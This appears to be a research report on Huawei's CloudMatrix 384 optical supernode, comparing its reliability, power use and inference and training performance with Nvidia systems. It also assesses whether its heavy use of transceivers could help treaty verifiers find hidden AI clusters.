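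These short dropouts, called link flaps, are much more common than dead modules. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reproduces an industry projection of one flap every 48 seconds in a cluster with ten million modules. At that rate, 6,912 modules would have one flap every 19 hours. In the same projection, a module fails outright only every few days, several hundred times less often than Huawei's rate implies, so estimates of optical reliability seem to differ in what they count as a failure.

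*SHIFT* (2025), a paper on network faults, cites data from Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, which attributes 6.7% of its training failures to optics. An ordinary cluster has 2.5 to 4 optical modules per chip, according to Huawei's page, and CloudMatrix 384 has 18. If Alibaba's clusters have the ordinary number and nothing else changed, optics would cause roughly a quarter to a third of all failures in a CloudMatrix cluster. This assumes no rerouting, so it is an upper estimate.

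Huawei's main response to failures in CloudMatrix 384 was faster repair. In May 2025 Huang Jin, a vice president of Huawei's cloud division, described a standard of noticing a fault within one minute, locating it within three and recovering within ten (Zhang 2025, *华为云黄瑾:昇腾云CloudMatrix 384 超节点六大科技创新,定义下一代AI基础设施*). If each recovery took ten minutes, 720 stoppages a year would take up 120 hours, or 1.4% of the time. Huang also said that Huawei's monitoring software now catches 90% of hardware faults, up from 40%. The remaining 10% matter because an unnoticed fault can slow a job for much longer than ten minutes.

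For the Atlas 950, Huawei changed the hardware as well. Xu acknowledged that existing optical cables "fall short when it comes to reliability" and said Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable. The links detect a fault and switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds, without disrupting running software. Huawei's product page lists "2+2 optical path protection" between cabinets, which probably means two spare paths for every two in use. If so, part of the reliability comes from installing more optics.

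There is little evidence from outside Huawei on how well its fixes work. China Research Collective reports that a training job on CloudMatrix 384 in June 2026 ran for more than 1,500 steps without interruption. Those steps could have taken hours or days, and a single supernode should lose a module only about every 13 days, so an uninterrupted run would be unsurprising even without the fixes.

### Why Nvidia dropped its own optical design

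Patel and colleagues attribute the high price, power use and unreliability of Nvidia's abandoned 256-chip system, the DGX H100 NVL256, to its optical transceivers and two-tier network. CloudMatrix 384 also uses optical transceivers and a two-tier network.

Each Blackwell sends 7,200 gigabits per second over the scale-up network, so linking the chips optically would take nine 800G modules at the chip's end and nine at the switch. At 16 to 17 watts each, the modules would use about 300 watts per chip and add 15% to the power of an NVL72. With 1.6T modules, nine per chip would be enough for both ends. Patel and colleagues estimate that these cost about $1,000 each, or $9,000 per chip, while Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's improved Blackwell at roughly $40,000. The modules also might not fit on the front of the server.

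Huawei's modules are slower and much cheaper. Architects' Tech Alliance puts them below $200 each, or less than $3,600 per Ascend and $1.4 million for the supernode. Nvidia's customers would have paid far more to link a larger group of chips, which were already strong, and copper could connect 72 of them.

Epoch AI lists a 576-chip Nvidia system for 2028 that uses copper inside each rack and optical links between racks, which keeps the number of optical modules down.

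### Cheap electricity and scarce silicon

Patel and colleagues argue that the trade-off suits China because its AI industry is short of advanced chips but not of power. Since 2011, China has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. Huawei could make 1.05 million 910C chips from its TSMC dies. If it put them all into supernodes, they would use about 1.5 gigawatts, roughly a thousandth of the capacity China has added.

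The extra electricity also costs little. CloudMatrix 384 uses about 317 kilowatts more than an Nvidia system with the same computing power, which would use about 242. Tom's Hardware reports that electricity costs as little as $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions. At that price, running the system at full power all year would add about $155,000 to the electricity bill. China Research Collective estimates that a supernode costs 127 to 162 million yuan, or about $18 to 23 million, including three years of service. The source is weak, but even if the true price were half that, the extra electricity would cost less than 2% of the supernode's price per year.

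*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes an American site with the reverse problem, where power was the limit. Its engineers capped each GB200 chip at 960 watts, 80% of the maximum. The power saved let them install more chips, and the cluster as a whole did about 11% more work. An operator with spare power and too few chips would instead run every chip at full speed.

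But abundant power does not solve the most important shortage, which is of processor dies and high-bandwidth memory, because making up for weaker chips takes more of both. Matching one Blackwell's arithmetic takes 3.2 Ascends, which contain more than six dies and about 26 stacks of memory, compared with two dies and eight stacks in the Blackwell. The Blackwell's stacks are newer and larger, but the Ascends still use more memory in total, 410 gigabytes against 192. One supernode contains 768 dies and 3,072 stacks.

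Epoch AI expects memory to be the tightest limit on Huawei's output. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but only about 240,000 of them will have high-bandwidth memory made in China. All 1.5 million chips together would equal 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Cheap electricity and larger supernodes cannot close that gap.

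The supernode's UB network also needs 448 switch chips across its two tiers to connect 384 Ascends. If SMIC makes them on the same production lines as the processors, Huawei can get fewer Ascends, but if they come from an older process, they use little scarce manufacturing capacity.

The better argument for the design is that a fixed stock of chips does more work when the chips wait less for data. China can buy more transceivers and electricity, and a 10% gain in work per chip would be equivalent to adding 38 Ascends and 307 memory stacks to every supernode. The trade is therefore worthwhile if the larger group's gain in output per chip exceeds the production lost to the switches.

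## How far the larger system makes up for the weaker chip

A chip's rated speed is how fast it would calculate if its data always arrived on time. The share of that speed it reaches in practice is its utilisation. Connecting it to more chips can raise its utilisation but not its rated speed.

A single Ascend die uses nearly as much of its peak computing speed as an Nvidia chip does. Zuo and colleagues measured one at 77% to 83% of its peak on 8-bit matrix multiplication. On attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, the die reached 65%, compared with 67% for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links for the Chinese market. Utilisation falls much further when thousands of chips train one model. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) cites a Huawei training run on about 6,000 Ascends that reached 30%.

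### Which work gains from a large group

Text generation with large mixture-of-experts models gains the most from the larger system. Each layer of DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts, so if only a few chips share the model, each chip has to run many experts one after another. Huawei's engineers spread the work over 160 chips, or 320 dies, and gave each die one expert, an approach called wide expert parallelism. The different experts fill 256 dies, spare copies that even out the load fill 32, and copies of a "shared" expert that processes every token fill the last 32. DeepSeek itself uses groups of 144 Nvidia GPUs, with three experts on each GPU.

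Exchanging data between dies and experts creates a lot of traffic. A die sends 7.5 kilobytes to each of the eight experts chosen for a token, and each expert sends 14 kilobytes back, for a total of 172 kilobytes per layer, or about 10 megabytes per token across the whole model. Even so, a chip generating about 1,900 tokens per second would send only 20 to 25 gigabytes per second on average, some 6% of its bandwidth on the Unified Bus (UB) network.

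The speed matters because the data moves in bursts, and a chip cannot finish a layer until the last piece arrives. Zuo and colleagues timed these bursts with 256 dies and 128 tokens per die. Sending the tokens out and collecting the results took 301 microseconds on CloudMatrix 384 and 554 microseconds on H800s with an ordinary 400-gigabit network. Over about sixty layers, the difference adds up to 15 milliseconds each time the model runs.

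Software can keep a chip working during part of this wait by alternating between two batches, so that the chip calculates on one while the data for the other is travelling. Zuo and colleagues report that this raised generation speed by 6% to 9% on CloudMatrix 384, while developers using H100 clusters had reported 35%. Nvidia's users can therefore recover much of the time they lose to their slower network, which makes the advantage of Huawei's network smaller in practice than in the raw timings.

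Other kinds of work gain little from the larger system. Reading prompts depends mostly on arithmetic, and Huawei's engineers used groups of only 16 chips for it. Smaller models also need few chips. The documentation for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, describes a setup that serves DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 50 milliseconds per token on eight Ascend cards of the CloudMatrix generation. Eight cards fit in one node, so this setup would not use the optical links. An operator who runs fifty separate copies of such a model gains almost nothing by linking them.

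### The DeepSeek-R1 test

Huawei itself ran the most detailed public test of CloudMatrix 384, together with SiliconFlow, on a supernode in Huawei's cloud. They used 256 of its 384 chips, 160 to generate answers and 96 to read prompts of about 4,000 tokens. They rounded the DeepSeek model's parameters to 8-bit integers, but its scores on 16 benchmarks stayed close to those of DeepSeek's own service. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, for example, it scored 90.82 against 91.05.

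The engineers took their Nvidia comparison figures from DeepSeek's publications about its H800 clusters and from results SGLang's developers had published for the H100, rather than running Nvidia chips in their own tests.

| | Ascend 910C (Huawei) | H100 (SGLang) | H800 (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per second per chip, ordinary run | 5,655 | 6,288 | 4,026 |
| The same, with ideal or near-ideal load balance | 6,688 | 7,417 | 7,839 |
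| Generated tokens per second per chip | 1,943 | 2,172 | 2,325 |
| Prompt tokens per trillion operations of rated speed, ideal balance | 4.45 | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| Generated tokens per trillion operations of rated speed | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.17 |

The best-known result, 6,688 prompt tokens per second per chip, is a projection that assumes the tokens spread evenly across the model's experts. In the run as configured, each chip processed 5,655 tokens per second.

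For generation, each chip worked on 96 answers at once and added a token to each every 49.4 milliseconds, for a total of 1,943 tokens per second. To get the interval under 15 milliseconds, the engineers cut the batch to eight answers. Each answer then arrived 3.3 times as fast, but the chip's output fell by a factor of 3.6, to 538 tokens per second. The generation figures, like SGLang's, are based on the assumption that the model guesses an extra token correctly 70% of the time.

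The 910C's output was thus about 10% lower than the H100's in both halves of the test. Zuo and colleagues base their claim to beat Nvidia on the last two rows of the table, which show output divided by the chip's rated speed. The 910C is ahead on that measure because its rated speed is 24% lower than the H100's, while its output is only about 10% lower.

For generation, it is better to compare the chips' output per unit of memory bandwidth than per unit of arithmetic performance. Producing a token takes little arithmetic, but the chip has to read the model and the conversation from memory each time, so memory speed usually sets the limit. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second for the 910C and 3.3 for the H100. For each terabyte per second of bandwidth, the 910C generated 607 tokens per second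 and the H100 658. This puts Huawei 8% behind, compared with a 17% lead when output is divided by arithmetic performance.

Efficiency per rated operation also leaves out the electricity, the switches and the 18 transceivers per chip. In 2025, a buyer with unrestricted access to Nvidia's products would have compared CloudMatrix 384 with Blackwell, not with the H100.

The test also never ran the same chips in smaller groups, so it cannot separate the network's contribution from that of the chips and software. One part comes close to isolating the network's effect. Serving systems store intermediate results to avoid processing the same prompt twice, and Huawei keeps these in memory pooled across all the CPUs. The chips processed prompts up to 1.52 times as fast when they fetched these results over UB as when they used the virtual private cloud (VPC) plane. But that plane is the slowest of the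 three networks, so the comparison makes UB look better than one with a faster network would.

Huawei Cloud's production system did somewhat better than the test. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* describes a setup using all 768 dies, 288 for the experts and 480 for attention, that reaches a peak of 2,400 tokens per second per chip at about 50 milliseconds, about 10% above the H100's figure. Even on this network, sending tokens to the experts and back took at least a quarter of the time the expert layers needed.

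### What DeepSeek gets from newer Ascends

DeepSeek has since provided evidence on Huawei's next generation, the Ascend 950. The first figures come from a leaked transcript of a July 2026 session in which the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions. According to the transcript, Liang said that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, and that these equalled about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

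Cunningham checked this four-to-one ratio against specifications and a model of serving speed. The ratio holds for answering users, where Cunningham estimates that one Blackwell matches three to five Ascends. The ratio is about two to one for memory capacity and bandwidth alone, and eight to ten to one for training a frontier model. Cunningham also estimates that 16,000 Ascends serving mostly DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash model could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek's paying customers used perhaps 3 to 10 trillion a day, so the fleet could plausibly have handled that demand.

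TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek released its inference code and said Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. In measurements DeepSeek published in December 2026, requests over two hours averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens per second, or one every 7 milliseconds. That is twice as fast as the strictest setting in the CloudMatrix test, though with a different model. Most of the input came from stored results, which greatly reduced the computation the chips had to do.

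DeepSeek compared these figures with those of an unnamed rival chip, which UDN's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%* identifies as a Blackwell. At DeepSeek's prices, an Ascend 950DT earned $17.60 an hour and the Blackwell $47.50, so the Ascend did 37% as much paid work. TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* puts the Ascend's rated arithmetic speed at 17.9% of the rival's. Relative to the Blackwell, the Ascend therefore did about twice as much work as its rating suggests.

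Memory accounts for much of the gap, since the 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of a Blackwell. The gap also depends on how many users the chip serves at once. TMTPost reports that the Ascend trailed by 7% with eight users and by 64% with 256. With more users, the chip does more arithmetic for each pass over the model in memory, and arithmetic is where Huawei is weakest.

Deutsche Bank estimates that DeepSeek keeps about 80% of its revenue on the 950DT after the cost of serving, according to UDN, but warns that DeepSeek may pay less for the chips than other customers. DeepSeek did not disclose what it pays for chips, energy or maintenance, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*.

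The size of DeepSeek's groups is stronger evidence than the revenue. According to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, DeepSeek spread the model's experts over 64 cards instead of 32, on optical supernodes of 128 chips. Generation per card rose from 2,469 tokens per second to about 6,800. The same update included new software for communication and attention, so the wider spread explains only part of the increase. DeepSeek's best published result on Huawei hardware therefore needed fast links and fast memory on each chip, but not a larger group than the 72 cards in one Nvidia rack. A model with many more parameters than V4.1 Flash might still need a larger group.

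### Training on Ascend

Training is harder for Huawei than serving. It depends more on arithmetic, and all the chips have to exchange updates at every step, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. A serving system can send requests to other machines when one fails, but a training run usually has to stop and restart from the last saved copy of the model.

The best-known attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips was DeepSeek's R2. Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman counted 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. In 2025, companies such as ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for serving and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

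By 2026 the record was more mixed. Huawei said that DeepSeek had used its chips for part of V4 Flash's training, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. Quartz (2026) notes that the size of that part is unknown, and "training" covers very different jobs. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, is the most demanding. In much of post-training, the pre-trained model writes and grades answers, which is similar to serving users. Cunningham concludes that 16,000 Ascends could do much of DeepSeek's post-training, and that nothing public shows DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them.

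The strongest evidence on pre-training comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators without ever having to roll back to an earlier state. Only about 48 billion parameters are active for each token, and Cunningham estimates the whole run at 10²⁵ operations, or about 33 days on that cluster. Meituan has not published the run's actual duration, utilisation or failure rate. The model scores well below the leading ones on outside benchmarks.

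Meituan also provides a rare figure for the benefit of grouping chips. It says that arranging them in supernodes of up to 48 machines raised pre-training throughput by about 30%. On a 384-chip system, that gain would be like adding about 115 chips. Meituan did not describe the baseline layout, so the figure may overstate the benefit.

Cunningham infers that Meituan used the older Ascend 910B, because the company said each accelerator had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes, and the 910C has 128. But SGLang's documentation for the 910C generation counts each of a card's two dies as a separate device with 64 gigabytes. CloudMatrix 384 also has exactly 48 nodes. Meituan may therefore have been counting dies. If so, its cluster had about 25,000 chips, or some 65 CloudMatrix supernodes, and LongCat would be the largest known training run on the system. Cunningham's time estimate would barely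 change, since a 910C die is about as fast as a whole 910B.

Huawei's chips may be able to train a leading model, but much more slowly than Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days (range 33 to 146) to pre-train a model like Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model of 2026. The same number of Nvidia's improved Blackwells could in theory do it in about five days. The final run may also account for a fifth or less of the computing a new model requires, because developers first test many designs on smaller runs. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training. Huawei expects its systems to be widely used for training in 2027.

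### Is the software ready?

Software determines how much of the hardware's speed a developer can use. Nvidia's platform, CUDA, has been in development the longest and has had the most users. Developers told Blablová and Rahman's sources in 2025 that Huawei's equivalent, CANN, was bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. Huawei had to send engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to move their training code to CANN.

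Analysts disagree about how far CANN has come. Epoch AI still calls it years behind CUDA. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe Huawei's ecosystem as "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to run mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. They base this on tests of the Ascend 950 and on the programming tools DeepSeek released for it in September 2026.

Both can be right about different users. DeepSeek has engineers who can rewrite the low-level code and full support from Huawei, while other developers have less to work with. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* reports that DeepSeek's new libraries for matrix multiplication and expert communication run only on the Ascend 950 series, so they can't be used on the 910Cs in CloudMatrix 384. The matrix library had 515 stars, a rough measure of interest, on the code-sharing site GitHub,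 while DeepSeek's Nvidia version had 8,522.

The jump from 2,469 to 6,800 tokens per second shows that a determined customer can get far more out of an Ascend, but also that until late 2026 even DeepSeek was getting much less than the chip could deliver.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Better networks and software only help Huawei make better use of the chips it can produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million. For 2026, it expects 5.9 million from Nvidia, about four times as many as from Huawei. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's share is the "less than 4%" mentioned earlier, and even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty it is only 6%.

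Those percentages compare rated speeds, but the work a chip does at a given rated speed varies by task. If all of Huawei's chips beat their ratings by as much as the 950DT did in DeepSeek's service, Huawei's share would be nearly 8% for that kind of work. For frontier training, Cunningham's ratio is eight to ten to one, compared with roughly five to one in rated arithmetic, which would put the share nearer 2%.

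The gain from any network is also limited. Even if a perfect network raised Huawei's training utilisation from 30% to 100%, while Nvidia's customers reached only 30%, Huawei's 2026 chips would still do about 13% as much work as Nvidia's. Epoch AI therefore judges that large systems could narrow the gap in delivered performance, but that there are too few results from real workloads to assume these systems close it.

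Epoch AI does not expect the shortfall to shrink quickly. If Huawei had to rely on memory made in China, its output would be about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text, the share would rise from 1.4% in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory factories, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, about an eighth to a sixth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

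## The argument that heavy use of optics makes a cluster easier to detect

Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, but CloudMatrix 384 uses 18 transceivers for each one. If every country without the best chips had to build this way, outsiders might be able to find its AI clusters by watching its purchases of transceivers. The argument has four premises:

1. Countries that cannot buy the best AI chips build systems that rely heavily on optical links.
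2. These systems need more transceivers per unit of computing power than ordinary AI clusters do.
3. Outsiders can observe the purchases of transceivers.
4. Outsiders can tell these purchases apart from purchases for other uses, such as ordinary data centres and telephone networks.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. A country could fill its clusters with optics and leave no trace in foreign trade records if its own factories made the modules. It could also import modules openly and say they were for its phone companies.

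The idea that restricted countries turn to optics comes from Huawei's example, and Huawei has publicly linked its large systems to its limited chip supply. Computer Weekly's *Huawei unveils interconnects to address large scale AI infrastructure bottlenecks* reports that Xu promised in the Atlas 950 keynote to meet long-term demand with supernodes based on the chip processes "practically" available to mainland China. This is one company's strategy, and other restricted countries may lack the engineers to copy it.

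### Why treaty verifiers look for hidden clusters

Researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit the development of the most powerful AI systems. Governments would sign one only if they could verify that the others were complying. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements or for ways to verify them. The lowest threshold it lists is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and others that would monitor computing power above that of 16 H100s. One CloudMatrix 384 has about 18 times that much computing power.

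Inspectors can visit the data centres that a government declares, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centres, and large collections of chips scattered over many places, as a separate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

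Most proposals start with the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because secret sites may be hard to find and new training methods let several small sites work as one. The chip supply chain is also narrow. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory in quantity.

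Huawei's chips are a weak point in this plan. SMIC makes some of them in China, and Huawei obtained others through an intermediary. A government that kept inspectors out of its factories could own many unregistered chips.

Someone building a cluster with chips that nobody has counted would still have to connect them, so transceiver purchases could serve as a second check. This check would also be harder to avoid by splitting the cluster among several buildings, because each part would need its own optics and total purchases would be similar.

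### What verification researchers say about equipment suppliers

The practice of watching equipment purchases comes from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how intelligence agencies follow the international trade in nuclear equipment through informants, intercepted shipments and shared intelligence. The Iran nuclear deal also required Iran to report a wide range of nuclear-related purchases to an oversight body.

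Baker suggests something similar for AI. Verifiers could look for undeclared data centres by monitoring purchases of the equipment needed to build and run them, and then inspect suspected sites. This is the closest the verification literature comes to the argument about optics, but Baker does not single out transceivers or estimate how many a hidden cluster would need.

One of Baker's nuclear cases shows how purchase records can help. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria stopped the deliveries after a building at Dair Alzour was destroyed, and the IAEA later concluded that Syria had very likely been trying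 to build a secret reactor.

In Baker's account, however, the barite did not lead the IAEA to the site. After Israel bombed the building, Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA what it had been. The barite records later strengthened the case by contradicting Syria's explanation. Baker finds that tips from intelligence agencies also prompted the IAEA's investigations of secret sites in Iran and North Korea. Transceivers have even more innocent uses than barite, so records of their purchase would probably also serve as supporting evidence about a place or buyer already under suspicion.

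Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that governments search customs data for unusual movements of key components, such as a surge of imports far above the needs of a region's declared data centres. Banks could also flag large purchases of specialised AI hardware. Their main example of a component is the GPU. The evasion techniques they list include making chips locally and buying through shell companies.

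The draft treaty would also use the previous few years of sales records from companies that make and distribute AI chips, and international inspectors would check samples of those records. They are far easier to interpret than a transceiver seller's records because they identify the buyers of a part that has few uses outside AI.

Suppliers are most useful to verifiers when few companies could do the same job. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a country could hide a large cluster on the seabed. The country would need pressure vessels, which only the 14 to 17 countries that can build full-sized submarines are equipped to make. It would also need one of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay power cables. A data centre on land needs concrete, steel and cooling,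 which tens of thousands of firms can supply. Partly for this reason, Teague and colleagues think a country would be more likely to hide a cluster at a disguised or underground site on land.

Transceivers fall between these cases. Only specialised manufacturers can make fast ones, but almost every large data centre buys them.

Outsiders can sometimes read Chinese purchase records. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) covers procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, in which Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed AI chips for about $1.7 million. An analyst who can find 56 chips in such records could easily find a million transceivers. But C4ADS also found that buyers often hid Nvidia GPUs inside large orders for many products, and a secret project would have little reason to publish its contracts.

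Koopmanschap and Barten's review shows how little attention the idea has received. Their table of methods for finding hidden computing capacity has eight categories:

- satellites
- aircraft
- electricity records
- geophysical measurements
- cyber and signals intelligence
- whistleblowers
- informants and interviews
- monitoring where AI researchers work

None of these covers purchases of networking parts or any other non-chip equipment. The text mentions sales records only in passing. A separate table on controlling new chips includes illegal chip trade and financial intelligence, but it also covers only chips.

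The review groups similar methods together, so a suggestion about components could be folded into a broader category. Baker's 2023 paper, which proposes monitoring equipment purchases, is not among the eight proposals. The missing category therefore shows that the idea is undeveloped, but is not evidence that anyone has tested and rejected it.

### The optical intensity of CloudMatrix 384

Comparing the optical intensity of clusters shows whether optics-heavy systems need more transceivers per unit of computing power. Optical intensity is the number of 400G-equivalent transceivers in a cluster divided by its computing power in H100e, with an 800G module counted as two. The calculations below are original to this reference and use published specifications.

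An Ascend 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100e, so the 384 chips in a supernode total about 292 H100e. The supernode uses 6,912 modules of 400G, which gives an optical intensity of about 24 modules per H100e.

Huawei's rule of thumb of 2.5 to 4 modules per GPU for ordinary clusters mixes two module speeds. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs needs either 2,500 modules of 200G or 4,000 of 400G, so the lower figure is only 1.25 modules per GPU in 400G equivalents. Each H100 normally has a 400G link to the scale-out network, so 4 is the right figure for comparison. Two tiers of fibre links with a module at each end also give 4 modules per GPU. An H100 cluster therefore has an optical intensity of about 4, a sixth of CloudMatrix 384's.

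A cluster of 100,000 H100e is a useful size for comparing the totals, and Teague and colleagues use it as their example of a hidden cluster for training a frontier model. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, calculate that such a cluster could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in four days. To reach this size, Huawei would need about 342 supernodes, with 131,000 chips and 2.4 million modules, while a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 400,000 modules.

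The price of the modules would be noticeable too. Architects' Tech Alliance gives an upper limit of $200 per module, at which 2.4 million would cost about $470 million. Wasil and colleagues want banks to flag transactions like a single payment of that size to a foreign supplier, though a careful buyer would split it up.

China has already built on almost this scale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100e in August 2026, from a mix of 910C and older 910B chips. If all of that computing power were in CloudMatrix supernodes, the site would contain 1.9 million optical modules. The true number is probably lower, because ordinary servers with 910B chips need far fewer.

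A cluster with more optics also needs more maintenance. At Huawei's published failure rate of 4 modules per 1,000 a year, the CloudMatrix cluster would lose about 9,500 modules a year and the H100 cluster about 1,600. The replacement orders would be tiny compared with the original purchase, but the repairs might matter more to verifiers because people have to do them. Teague and colleagues point out that technicians must unplug and reseat faulty transceivers and clean the fibres by hand. More repairs therefore mean more workers who know about a hidden site and might talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the simplest methods to set up, but the programmes' success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

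### How the result changes with other measures

The H100e is based on peak arithmetic speed, which is only one way to compare chips. The table shows how many transceivers CloudMatrix 384 uses for each H100's worth of performance under five measures. An ordinary H100 cluster uses 4 transceivers per H100 under every measure.

| Measure of performance | One 910C compared with one H100 | CloudMatrix modules per H100's worth | Compared with an H100 cluster |
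|---|---|---|---|
| Inference speed, from DeepSeek's research | 0.60 | 30 | 7.5 times |
| Peak 8-bit operations (H100e) | 0.76 | 24 | 5.9 times |
| Peak 16-bit operations (BF16) | 0.79 | 23 | 5.7 times |
| Tokens generated in Huawei's test | 0.89 | 20 | 5.0 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.97 | 19 | 4.6 times |

Switching to BF16, a 16-bit number format that developers often use in training, barely changes the result. Memory bandwidth is the most favorable measure for Huawei because the 910C almost equals the H100 on it.

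The two measures of inference (running a trained model) differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* gives the lower one. The higher one comes from the test by Zuo and colleagues, for which Huawei's engineers had tuned the software to their own chip and one particular model. A restricted country that bought the system without that help might get closer to 60%, and would then need more supernodes, and so more transceivers, for the same work.

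The comparison with Blackwell depends more on the network than on the chip. An NVL72 uses copper inside the rack, so its only optical modules are on the scale-out network. Each Blackwell has an 800G link to other racks, twice the H100's speed, so it needs 8 modules of 400G equivalent if this network has two tiers. Each Blackwell is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the optical intensity is 3.2 modules per H100e. CloudMatrix 384's is more than seven times as high. If the buyer gave each Blackwell only a 400G link, CloudMatrix 384's would be about 15 times as high.

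All these figures assume two tiers of scale-out switches, which is too few for a cluster this large. Two tiers of 128-port switches can connect at most 8,192 chips without blocking. Patel and Nishball write that a fully connected cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs three tiers of 128-port switches, or four tiers of the 64-port InfiniBand switches that Nvidia sold at the time. They add that the fourth tier raises the number of transceivers by a third. Each extra non-blocking tier adds two fibre modules per chip for a 400G link, and four for an 800G link.

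| Cluster of 100,000 H100e | Chips | 400G-equivalent modules per chip | Optical intensity | Total 400G equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384, two scale-out tiers | 131,000 | 18 | 24 | 2.4 million |
| CloudMatrix 384, three scale-out tiers | 131,000 | 20 | 26 | 2.6 million |
| H100, two tiers | 100,000 | 4 | 4 | 400,000 |
| H100, three tiers | 100,000 | 6 | 6 | 600,000 |
| Blackwell NVL72, two tiers | 40,000 | 8 | 3.2 | 320,000 |
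| Blackwell NVL72, three tiers | 40,000 | 12 | 4.8 | 480,000 |

The third tier increases the H100 cluster's transceiver purchases by half and Huawei's by only a ninth, so Huawei's system needs 4.4 times as many transceivers as an H100 cluster, down from 5.9. Measuring performance by memory bandwidth as well lowers the ratio to 3.4, and this is the combination most favourable to Huawei among those considered here.

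Operators rarely pay for a full third tier. Patel and Nishball write that nobody builds a large GPU cluster in which every chip can reach every other at full speed, because the optics would cost too much. Operators usually build fast islands and connect them with fewer links. Meta, for example, made the links between its islands seven times slower than those inside them. A third tier like Meta's would add only about 0.3 modules per chip, which leaves the ratio close to six.

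Nvidia's customers can also replace some of the optics with copper cables, which can reach from the GPUs to the first switches if those switches are in the same racks as the servers. In a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, this saves 98,304 modules at the GPUs' end of the links, plus those at the other end. An H100 cluster with three tiers of switches and copper at the bottom would be back to 4 modules per chip.

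A third tier inside the supernode, which Huawei would need to connect more than 384 chips, would raise the optical intensity much more. At 32 modules per chip, it would reach 42, more than ten times that of the two-tier H100 cluster.

### What the extra transceivers would reveal

CloudMatrix 384 needs more transceivers per unit of computing power than Nvidia's systems, but only partly because its chips are weaker. It uses 4.5 times as many transceivers per chip as H100 systems, and the 910C's lower speed multiplies the gap by another 1.3. Most of the gap therefore comes from Huawei's decision to run the scale-up network over fibre, with enough links for all the chips to send at full speed. Chip performance matters more in the comparison with Blackwell, because Huawei needs 3.3 times as many chips for the same computing power and uses 2.25 times as many transceivers per chip.

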